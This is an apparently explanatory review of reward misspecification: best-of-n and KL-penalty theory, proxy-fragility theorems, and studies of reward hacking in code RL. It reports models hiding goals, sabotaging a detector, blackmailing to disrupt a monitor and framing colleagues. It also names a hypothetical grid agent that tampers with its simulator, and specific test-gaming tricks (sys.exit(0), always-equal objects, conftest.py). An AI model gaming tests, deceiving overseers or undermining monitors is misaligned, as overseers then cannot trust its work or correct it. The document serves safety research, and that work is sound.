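A similar thing can happen with mathematics problems, where each answer is simply right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume that right answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n sampling helps at first and then fails. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

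n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, this happens at about 7 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it takes about 3,000. As the number of samples grows further, the chance of choosing a right answer falls towards zero, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail.

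Developers cannot predict this failure from the tail of the scores alone. Zhang and colleagues made a reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10, which left the order of the answers unchanged. When they used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the altered scores, the gold score rose markedly and then collapsed. Best-of-n sampling would choose the same answers with either set of scores, because it uses only their order. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore proposes checking the actual quality of answers at each score rank, especially near the top. Developers need answers of known quality for this check, but not for measuring the tail.

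Rewards can also come from outside a reward model. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded for profit, since financial returns are known to have heavy tails. Capping the reward would prevent unlimited scores, but the agent would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. The heavy-tail theorem does not apply to pass-or-fail tests, such as those for code, because their scores are bounded, but models can still cheat on them.

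### One flawed score under training, selection and prompting

Where a scoring error occurs can matter as much as its size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* illustrates this with a model that has only five possible outputs, so every result can be calculated exactly.

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
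| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while proxy B overrates the most common output, a, which is worthless. The starting model's outputs have an average true value of 0.31.

The example compares three ways of optimising each proxy. "Training" can redistribute probability freely under a KL penalty that gradually weakens. "Selection" is best-of-n with up to 4,096 samples. "Prompting" can shift probability only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount, to represent the narrower range of changes that a prompt might make. The table gives the resulting average true values.

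| Method | Highest value with proxy A | Final value with proxy A | Final value with proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, selection does best at 8 samples, when output c wins most often. By 100 samples, average true value has fallen to 0.29, below where it started, because the rare outputs win most of the time. Prompting avoids nearly all of this decline because its limited range keeps it from concentrating on output e. That limit gives almost no protection with proxy B, because proxy B's worst error is on the output the model already produces most often. Selection also does badly with proxy B, where two samples cut true value from 0.31 to 0.18.

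In this example, KL divergence from the starting model is a poor measure of harm. Using proxy A to choose among eight samples moves the model 1.1 nats and more than doubles true value, while prompting with proxy B moves it only 0.44 nats and destroys most of the true value. A small change is therefore unsafe if it increases a fault the starting model already has. The example is too simple to show which method is safest for real language models, and real prompts may have much wider effects than this one.

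Optimising a prompt can also exploit a scorer in practice. In one production system described in the same paper, an automatic search for better instructions raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

### What staying close protects

Staying close to the starting model protects the average of any quantity that varies within a modest range. If the quantity's largest and smallest possible values differ by M, a policy that moves d nats from the starting model can change the average by at most M√(d/2). For true values between 0 and 1, a move of 0.02 nats can lower the average by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which is the full range, so it provides no protection.

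The guarantee is also useless if one rare action can do enormous harm, because M is then enormous. Suppose an agent's starting model would take a ruinous action once in a trillion decisions. As in the power-law example, a move of 0.02 nats is enough to raise that to once in a thousand. For a system that makes a million decisions a day, the average wait for the ruinous action falls from about 2,700 years to a minute and a half. A move of 10 nats would allow the action in nearly two out of five decisions. The KL penalty only permits these changes, and the reward would also have to favour the ruinous action for them to happen.

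Best-of-n sampling with 60,000 samples also has a divergence of about 10 nats, but it can make an output at most 60,000 times likelier, which keeps the chance of that action to at most 6 in 100 million. KL divergence uses the logarithm of how many times likelier an output becomes, so even a huge increase adds little to the divergence if the output remains rare.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself. When the ruinous action goes from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000,000. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward,

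true gain ≥ (1/r)(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the starting policy, χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and each gain is in standard deviations of its own reward. For example, if r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. A proxy gain below 0.6 guarantees nothing.

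In the language-model test, the KL and chi-squared penalties gave similar results. The starting policy had a gold score of 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.2. With the best KL penalty, the score rose to 16.8, and with the best chi-squared penalty, it rose to 16.9. A stricter penalty makes harmful behaviour harder to learn, but it also makes useful but rare behaviour harder to learn.

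Small changes in each action can also add up over a long task. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a policy to give insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, using a proxy that put too much weight on insulin's cost. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than usual at each step left patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual doses gave results no better than the starting policy's. Penalising unusual combinations of dose and patient condition reduced the health losses by about a third. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but not for an agent that acts many times.

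### How close a proxy must be

A proxy is safe to optimise if its error is small for every outcome. If its score is never more than 0.05 from the true value, the outcome with the highest score is at most 0.1 worse than the best possible. Tests of a reward model usually measure how often or how far it is wrong on a sample of cases, which gives a much weaker guarantee.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of it always drives true value to the lowest level possible in their model, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimisation. This is a far stronger condition than the lost gains that Kwa and colleagues describe. In one example, a railway junction has two switches and four possible settings, worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 to people, and the last setting causes a crash. A proxy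 that scores the first three correctly but gives the crash 1.0 is catastrophic, though it is wrong about only one setting. With twenty switches there are over a million settings, and one error of this kind is still enough to make a proxy catastrophic.

The requirement is less severe if many outcomes are perfect by human standards. Suppose a tenth of all outcomes have the highest possible value. If a proxy rates even one of them correctly, that outcome ranks first or ties for first, so optimisation need not end in the worst outcome. A catastrophic proxy must therefore be wrong about every perfect outcome and at least one other outcome. Goals that can be fully met in many ways are safer in this respect than goals that always leave something to improve.

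In a world that varies continuously, no test of average accuracy can rule out every catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a very narrow spike of high value to the true objective at the worst outcome. A narrower spike is less likely to show up in any sample of cases.

They also consider proxies that include everything people value but trade those values off wrongly, like the linear proxy in the ten-goods example. An agent with such a proxy will at least take every opportunity to improve one value without worsening the others. But some proxy of this kind will favour the outcome people like least among those that leave no such opportunity. That outcome could be a restaurant that serves as many cheap meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

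These theorems show that dangerous proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues describe their narrow spike as unnatural and expect that the most natural proxies that pass a strict test would serve people well. Optimisation also has to find the spike. If the worst outcome starts with a probability of one in a trillion, raising that to one half moves the distribution about 13 nats from the starting model, which is too far for an optimiser restricted to small changes.

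In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence about less contrived proxies. They generated random pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids, and mixed each pair to produce proxies at various distances from the true reward. As they optimised the proxy, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. They measured distance as an angle, which is zero when two rewards rank all policies identically. If the angle is below 90 degrees, optimising the proxy from a typical starting policy at first increases true reward too. Later the policy reaches the limits of what the world allows, and the remaining ways to raise the proxy may lower true reward.

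Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule that ends optimisation when the proxy gain from each further unit of change in behaviour falls below a fixed fraction of its greatest possible rate. That fraction is the sine of the largest angle the developer thinks possible, or 17% for an angle of 10 degrees and 87% for 60 degrees. The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Developers could estimate the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, but the rule is not guaranteed to prevent a decline if the real angle is larger than their estimate.

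## Why objectives that score only outcomes may lead capable systems to catastrophe

The existence of a dangerous proxy is only weak evidence that developers will end up with one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a stronger result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their assumptions, any way of specifying a proxy that conveys too little about people's preferences leads a sufficiently capable agent to do worse, on average, than an agent that knows nothing. The breadth argument can therefore be tested numerically by comparing how much information a safe proxy must contain with how much pretraining can supply.

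Marklund and colleagues' theorem is about consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome, not how the agent reached it. For example, a company might reward a coding agent whenever its finished program passes the tests. The theorem does not cover objectives that score actions directly, which they call deontological. Imitation is the usual example, and pretraining is a form of it, since the network gets credit for predicting each word that a person wrote.

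Outcome scores let developers ask for things that nobody knows how to do. A developer who doesn't know how to cure cancer could still reward an agent for curing it, whereas an agent that only copied people would have no cure to copy. But the agent chooses the method, and some methods that raise the score are extreme. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the danger with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food, his water and his daughter.

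### An agent that knows the world and a proxy fixed in advance

In the model, a designer's preferences give every possible outcome a true reward r between −1 and 1. Because nobody can write r out in full, the designer gives an agent a proxy reward r̂ before the agent has learned anything about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Its performance is the expected true reward of that policy, averaged over everything the designer was unsure of.

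Marklund and colleagues compare this performance with two reference points, which resemble the baseline and orthogonal values in their later definition of catastrophe. "Contemporary value" is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. It is usually close to baseline value, which is how well things go if nobody deploys an agent. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over, and the world will go on as before. The two values can differ if the agent must act and blind actions cause damage, as they might if an untrained network had to operate a power station's switches.

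"Primordial value" is the best that a fully capable agent achieves, by the designer's standards, when it maximises a reward unrelated to those standards. For instance, a superintelligent robot might maximise the score that a random network gives to its camera images, and the highest-scoring images might look nothing like the present world. Orthogonal value involves a simple course of events unrelated to what people want, rather than such an agent. Marklund and colleagues say they first tried a definition based on an agent with an unrelated goal, but dropped it because it depended on what such an agent would be likely to achieve in the environment, which is not obvious.

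The same facts matter for the theorem, because its conclusion is significant only if primordial value is near zero and contemporary value is well above it. The theorem assumes this gap, which is close to assuming that a capable agent with almost any goal would wreck the world. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to other researchers' attempts to prove related claims about agents seeking power. The model also fails one of the tests that Kovarik and colleagues set for informative models, because it takes the value of each outcome as given. It contains no people, resources or physical laws that could explain why most outcomes are bad.

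### What a safe proxy must contain

In the theorem, I(r; r̂) is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. If the designer conveys preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must have at least this many bits. A human choice between two options conveys at most one bit.

The other important quantity is attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about. The designer does not know the environment, so the theorem uses expected attainability, which is the average over all the environments the designer thinks possible. Let p be the greatest expected attainability of any outcome, and t the safety threshold, below which performance counts as catastrophic. Let q be primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward behind it. The threshold can be anywhere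 from q up to contemporary value. Theorem 1 holds that if the agent performs at or above the threshold, then

I(r; r̂) ≥ D(t ‖ q) / p,

where

D(t ‖ q) = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q)).

D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability t and one with probability q. It is roughly the information needed to raise an agent's chance of a good outcome from q to t. Dividing D by p multiplies it by the number of different situations the designer has to prepare for.

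A simplified case in the paper shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0, and only one in a hundred is safe. An agent with an arbitrary goal then reaches a safe outcome 1% of the time. Guaranteeing a safe outcome takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information, and raising its chance to one half takes 2.3 bits. But the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose there are a million equally likely kinds of world, each with a different set of attainable outcomes. The agent brings about the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest, so the proxy has to rank outcomes well in every kind of world. If knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, the designer has to supply 2.3 bits for each kind of world, or 2.3 million bits in total, to raise the chance of a safe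 outcome to one half.

Marklund and colleagues describe this information as a contingency plan, a list of safe outcomes for the agent to try in turn. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will try about a million on average before it finds one it can bring about.

One hypothetical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective scores it on how few power outages occur and whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. The new code would fail the simulation tests, so the agent also changes the simulator so that the code passes. Both scores are excellent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that wrote random code would be much safer, because the engineers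 would never accept its changes.

Once the engineers notice this trick, they can add a rule against it. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch any particular failure, and that no single bad outcome is inevitable. But there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

### From two million bits to a million terabytes

Suppose the theorem's threshold is 0.5, the reference value q is 0.01, and the greatest attainability is one in a million. Then D(0.5 ‖ 0.01) is 2.33 bits, so a safe proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Letting the length of the message vary with its content could reduce this minimum by at most about 23 bits.

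The same formula gives an upper limit on how well an agent can do when its proxy has less information than this. In the table below, baseline value is 0.5 and orthogonal value is 0.01. The last column gives the smallest possible average loss as a share of the difference between these two values.

| Information in the proxy (bits) | Highest possible average value | Share of the distance lost |
|---|---|---|
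| 10,000 | 0.02 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.28 | 45% |
| 2,330,000 | 0.50 | 0% |

A hundred thousand human comparisons, about as many as OpenAI's 2022 experiments used, carry at most 100,000 bits. If the theorem's assumptions held, a perfect optimiser of a proxy built from those comparisons alone would destroy at least 89% of the value at stake. But a pretraining corpus of ten trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, contains 3.2 × 10^14 bits, more than a hundred million times as much as 2.33 million bits.

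Marklund and colleagues have a much larger requirement in mind. For the grid agent, an outcome is a whole history of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. If identifying one safe outcome takes a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, then D is about half of that for a threshold of 0.5. With an attainability of one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 × 10^18 bits. That is more than ten thousand times the size of the corpus, and about 600,000 times what Llama 3.1 405B could store if each of its 405 billion weights held 16 bits of information about human preferences.

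This second calculation assumes that identifying a safe outcome takes as much information as describing one, but the two amounts can be very different. A history may fill a terabyte with sensor readings that matter to nobody. The theorem depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one history in a hundred is safe, identifying a safe one takes 6.6 bits, however long the histories are. It would take a full terabyte only if one history in 2 to the power of eight trillion were safe.

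The earlier Minecraft example shows how large the difference can be. A complete description of a world with a billion cells and 440 kinds of block takes 8.8 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes. Suppose the player is satisfied with any world in which ten million particular cells hold the right blocks. Identifying such a world takes only 88 million bits, which lowers the total requirement to about 4 × 10^13 bits if the threshold and attainability stay the same. The corpus could hold that much, but the weights of Llama 3.1 405B could not. If many different cities would please the player, the requirement falls further. The figure for the real world could be anywhere in this wide range, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

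### Whether pretraining supplies the missing information

The breadth argument can be read as claiming that pretraining provides the information that the designer cannot. By the first calculation, a corpus can hold far more information than is needed, but by the second it can hold far too little. The size of a corpus is also only an upper limit on what a model could learn from it about preferences, since much of the text is repetitive or about other things, such as chemistry or football results.

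The information also has to be in the proxy, because the agent in the theorem maximises its proxy exactly and nothing else affects its choices. It may learn from human writing precisely what the designer wanted and still choose whatever the proxy ranks highest. A reward model built from a pretrained network can bring a great deal of information from pretraining into the proxy, but a program that checks tests cannot. A test suite of 100 kilobytes holds at most 800,000 bits about what its author wants, which is below even the lower requirement, and training a more knowledgeable policy against it adds no information to the score. Broad knowledge helps with such an objective only if training produces a model whose choices depend on more than the score.

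A proxy with enough information could still be unsafe, because the theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient. People's choices and writing reflect a mix of what they ultimately want and what they think will achieve it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which even a slight confusion between the two makes a learned reward disastrous to optimise. Engineers, for instance, praise code that passes its tests because they want software that works, but a reward model may learn to value passing tests for its own sake. A larger corpus with the same confusion would not necessarily correct it.

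Pretraining does have one advantage that the theorem rules out. The proof assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward, so the proxy cannot reflect which outcomes are likely to be attainable. A reward model built from a language model contains a great deal of information about the world as well as about preferences. In the simplified case, if this information narrowed a million kinds of world to a thousand, the requirement would fall from 2.33 million bits to 2,330. Information about the present world might help less with an agent capable enough to create situations that nobody has written about.

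### How far preferences generalise

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other, even one that differs only in the colour of a door. This is the assumption that defenders of the breadth argument have most reason to reject, because many human preferences, such as the wish that nobody should die, cover vast numbers of outcomes at once.

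There is also evidence against strict independence. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons were better at judging answers outside those comparisons. That would be impossible if the value of one answer gave no information about the value of another.

*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* describes another lower bound that depends on preferences being fragmented. It applies to agents with unlimited computing power, however they communicate, and implies that aligning an agent with "all human values" is intractable. In the worst case, people and the agent need a separate agreement for each state of the world, and the number of states can grow exponentially. Neither result rules out a compact set of preferences that covers most of what matters.

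Marklund and colleagues address part of this objection in Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into known groups, give every outcome in a group the same reward, and keep the rewards of different groups independent. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the greatest expected attainability of any group, meaning the chance that the agent can bring about an outcome in that group. They argue that this hardly helps, because if a group's outcomes are all attainable in exactly the same environments, the group is no more attainable than any one of them, and the proxy still needs millions or billions of contingencies.

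That condition is very restrictive. Similar outcomes can be equally attainable on average but attainable in different environments, and grouping them then greatly lowers the bound. Suppose tomorrow's weather could follow any of a million equally likely patterns, and a good grid agent can keep the power on in all of them. Each detailed history of a normal day is attainable only if its own weather occurs, so its expected attainability is one in a million. But the group "the power stays on safely" contains a history for every pattern, so its attainability is close to 1. Grouping the histories therefore lowers the bound from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits.

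The bound can also fall if the agent can almost always leave things as they are and the proxy correctly gives that whole group of outcomes its highest score, because there is then little need for a contingency plan. Such an agent would be safe but useless, so designers who want more need further groups of outcomes that are both valuable and widely attainable.

A proxy may still fail to sort outcomes into these groups correctly when an agent is looking for exceptions. A score based on outage counts and simulation results would put the grid agent's tampering in the same group as a safely run grid. A better judge might notice the altered simulator, but a more capable agent might then find a deception that the judge cannot detect. Ordinary generalisation addresses the theorem's requirement for a separate instruction about every outcome, but it does not guarantee that the groups stay accurate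 at the extremes a powerful optimiser can reach. The experiments with reward models are a reason to doubt that they do.

### Which assumptions hold for language models

Marklund and colleagues write that their results "apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". This is partly right as a claim about objectives. The score for passing tests, a reward model fitted to human choices and a score based on written principles can all serve as a fixed r̂ that ranks outcomes. The theorem allows any method of making the ranking, provided the ranking carries limited information and does not depend on the environment. But the independence assumptions are also about human preferences and the world, and no pipeline makes those assumptions true.

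The theorem does not fit reward models for chatbots neatly. They score an answer, which is the model's own action, and usually not what the user does next. Even if the answer counts as an outcome, the model can write any answer to a given prompt, so every answer has an attainability of 1. The designer then needs contingencies only for different prompts, and reward models already generalise across prompts to a useful extent. The theorem fits scores for completing long tasks better, because an agent has to discover which results are possible and only the final result counts.

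The claim is weakest when it moves from objectives to the systems trained on them. The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses, from all possible policies, the one with the highest proxy score. Developers usually stop reinforcement learning early and deploy the model with its weights frozen. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model does not explicitly optimise the objective once deployed, though it may behave as if it did. They leave the question of when frozen models are safe to future work. The theorem therefore supports a prediction about a present-day model only if training has brought that model close to maximising the score.

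The proof also makes the less obvious assumption that the set of results an agent could bring about is statistically unrelated to what people want. This may be roughly right for an agent that can rearrange almost anything. But a customer-service model can only send messages and change some records, so nearly every result it could bring about resembles the present world, which people have already arranged to suit themselves. Even an arbitrary goal would usually leave that world intact. With a threshold of 0.5 and an attainability of one in a million, raising the reference value from 0.01 to 0.45 cuts the requirement from 2.33 million bits to about 7,000.

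The theorem is therefore much more relevant to systems with wide powers that keep searching for better ways to raise an outcome score. It is a serious warning about those systems because it shows how a proxy that worked well under weak optimisation could fail without malice or a single obvious error. It does not show that present language models are such systems, or that they lack as much information as the terabyte calculation implies.

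### Limited capability and the Goldilocks law

In the same model, a proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent does not optimise it too hard. In Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, the agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then shifts probability towards policies with higher proxy scores, while a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. λ sets the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent achieves contemporary value, and as λ grows without limit it picks the policy with the highest proxy score.

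The theorem applies when there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and when the best uninformed policies have some chance of differing in true value. Under these conditions, for any positive amount of information, some proxy with no more than that amount lets the agent do better than contemporary value at some level of optimisation pressure. If the proxy also has too little information to satisfy Theorem 1, full optimisation takes performance below the safety threshold, so suitably limited capability gives better results than either inaction or full optimisation.

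The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple k of the true reward plus unrelated random noise. As the pressure λ first rises from zero, true value grows at a rate of k times the variance in true value among the starting policies. If that variance is 0.04 and k is 0.1, the rate is 0.004 per unit of λ. The noise doesn't affect this first step because it raises the scores of bad policies as often as those of good ones. Under much stronger pressure, the agent ends up with the policies whose scores the noise raises most.

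This explains the rise and fall that researchers have measured with reward models, but it gives developers little practical guidance. It guarantees only that some proxy brings some improvement, possibly an extremely small one, and it does not show where the peak is. *Bounded AI might be viable* describes a more ambitious "Goldilocks Zone" of systems capable enough to deliver a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence but not capable enough to cause the main catastrophic risks. Theorem 3 does not show that this zone exists, because an agent could beat contemporary value slightly and become dangerous long before it cured any disease.

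The starting point in Marklund and colleagues' analysis is also unlike a language model. They interpret early stopping and KL penalties as limits on how much an agent learns about its environment. But a pretrained model has already learned a great deal about the world, including how to write software and persuade people, so keeping an agent close to that model does not keep it ignorant. The pretrained model has also learned about human preferences, which makes its ordinary behaviour far more useful than that of an untrained network. However, as the earlier example of a rare ruinous action showed, even a small KL divergence can permit a large increase in danger.

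Cross and colleagues recommend a different kind of limit, called a quantilizer. It picks at random from a top fraction of the available actions, such as the best 1%, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If it draws from the actions that a harmless policy would normally take, a 1% cutoff makes any one of them at most a hundred times more likely. This protects against rare disasters more firmly than a KL penalty, as long as the harmless policy almost never causes them. It also loses any benefit that only the most unusual actions could bring.

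### Learning preferences while the agent acts

The proxy in Theorem 1 is fixed before the agent learns about its environment, so the designer has to prepare for many contingencies. Marklund and colleagues suggest that online learning could avoid this. The designer could correct the agent while watching it act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn more about people's preferences from the environment.

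In the case with a million kinds of world, a designer who could wait until the agent knew which kind it was in would need to convey 2.33 bits instead of 2.33 million. Similarly, the grid agent's engineers could answer a question about the safety limits when the agent first proposed to change them, instead of having to anticipate every trick with sensors and simulators.

Waiting spares the designer from planning for outcomes that never become attainable, but the designer still has to identify a safe outcome among those that do. If that took a terabyte, the designer would have to convey about four trillion bits for a threshold of 0.5, far more than people could supply through yes-or-no answers. Online learning is therefore promising only if human preferences generalise well enough for a modest number of answers to settle a great many cases.

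The answers also have to arrive in time and reflect what people really want. An engineer can correct a bad change to a test system, but correcting one that has caused a nationwide blackout comes too late for the people the blackout harmed. The agent must ask about the right things, and an agent that is confidently wrong may not ask.

Continuing feedback can also become a target. Kovarik and colleagues point out that repeated training on human feedback amounts to maximising long-term human approval. An agent with that goal could gain approval by hiding problems or influencing the people who judge it. Cross and colleagues warn that a system that maximises its current objective might try to evade correction, because adopting a new objective would make it do worse on the current one. Online learning avoids the theorem's conclusion only if the agent treats corrections as evidence about what people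 want, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

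## Whether reinforcement learning on tasks overrides values learned earlier

Developers already score language models only on outcomes when they reward them for solving problems that a program can check. The model starts this training with whatever values it learned from human writing, so its behaviour directly tests the motivation version of the breadth argument. If that version is right, the model will accept a lower score rather than cheat.

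### Tests in place of judges

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts invoices by date. A reward model would score the answer as a whole, but an automatic checker only runs the program on some test cases and returns 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. The checker's score covers much less of what the developer wants, but it is more reliable on what it covers. Developers can therefore train against it for much longer than against a reward model.

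When tests check a model's work, the flaws it can exploit are in the tests and the software that runs them. In Python, the model's code can call sys.exit(0), which stops the program before any test has run and reports success, or return an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with. The model can also add a file named conftest.py that makes the testing software report failures as passes. A model has to be a fairly good programmer to use these tricks, and further training may make it a better one, whereas a policy that over-optimises a reward model tends to get worse at its work.

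Common training methods can reinforce a rare trick very strongly. In group relative policy optimisation, a common algorithm for tasks with checkable answers, the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt's weight in training is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose fifteen honest attempts at a problem too hard for the model score 0, and a sixteenth scores 1 through the trick of exiting early. The average is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the trick gets a weight of 3.9. On an easier problem that half the attempts solve, each honest success gets a weight of only 1. Once all sixteen attempts use the trick, every score equals the average and the model stops learning from that problem.

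### Anthropic's experiment with cheating at code

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied how such tricks affect the rest of a model's behaviour. They taught a pretrained model about the tricks either by continuing its pretraining on synthetic documents that described them, such as articles and blog posts, or by describing them in the instructions for each task. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs, selecting ones in which the tricks worked.

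The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to its coding tasks. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with people with malicious aims and tried to undermine oversight. The synthetic documents alone had not caused this. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide them. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, described one such response in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026). The model wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would not be happy with this. It then told the user that it aimed to be helpful and harmless.

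The researchers also asked the model to help write code for the study itself, a detector for reward hacking. In 12% of attempts, it tried to make the detector less effective. Nothing in its training had rewarded it for sabotaging research.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, which used human preferences and prompts like those in everyday chat. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A more varied set of safety prompts worked better, and so did preventing the model from cheating in the first place.

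Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar gap in models that had learned from bad examples rather than from rewards. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on code with undisclosed security holes, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest chat. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt asked for answers as a Python string. Mixing the good and bad examples had a similar effect. With insecure code as 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary prompts but 22.3% under the coding prompt. Training on good examples can therefore limit misaligned behaviour to certain contexts without removing it.

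The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested was to add a line to the instructions during training saying that reward hacking was acceptable in these tasks. The model still reward hacked in more than 99% of attempts, but its misalignment on the other tests was 75% to 90% lower. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has used it to train its production models.

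### Replications with open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this experiment exactly, because the environments and the model's weights are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes a version rebuilt at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. These were two sizes of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. All four models learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks and forbade their use. When the models instead learned about the tricks from some 70,000 synthetic documents, only the Olmo models learned to cheat.

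The researchers adapted Anthropic's six tests and used a stricter judge, which ignored gibberish and confusion. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can fabricate a violation. In another, the model can use blackmail to stop the firm from installing a system to monitor the model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses in some of the most misaligned runs.

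| Model and source of knowledge | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, instructions | 4.0 | 18 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructions | 4.1 | 4 | 18 |
| Olmo 32B, instructions | 6.4 | 27 | 7 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |

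Most of the increase came from one or two tests. The 65% rate of framing a colleague accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in that run's average. The evidence is also less certain than the table suggests, because the error bars are wide and the researchers picked the point in training at which they tested each model. Olmo 7B's increase was not clearly significant compared with a model trained in the same way without access to the tricks, because that model had also become more misaligned. GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed when the instructions described the tricks, and it became significantly less misaligned in a version that combined instructions and documents.

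Golechha and colleagues could not confirm the benefit of inoculation either. They tried six variants of the instructions on Olmo 7B, and the variants meant to inoculate produced the highest misalignment rates on the two most sensitive tests. They ran this experiment at only one KL penalty strength, and later found that training without the penalty might have produced more misalignment for inoculation to prevent.

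A second replication gave clearer results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B for only 24 steps on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on tests of deception, cooperation with misuse, blackmail and framing a colleague, while models that never learned to cheat did not. With inoculating instructions, models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

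Cheating can spread into wider misalignment, but not in every model or to the same degree. OpenAI's earlier post-training might have protected the GPT-OSS models that Golechha and colleagues used. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 70B had also been through post-training and still became misaligned.

### How cheating at code can change a whole character

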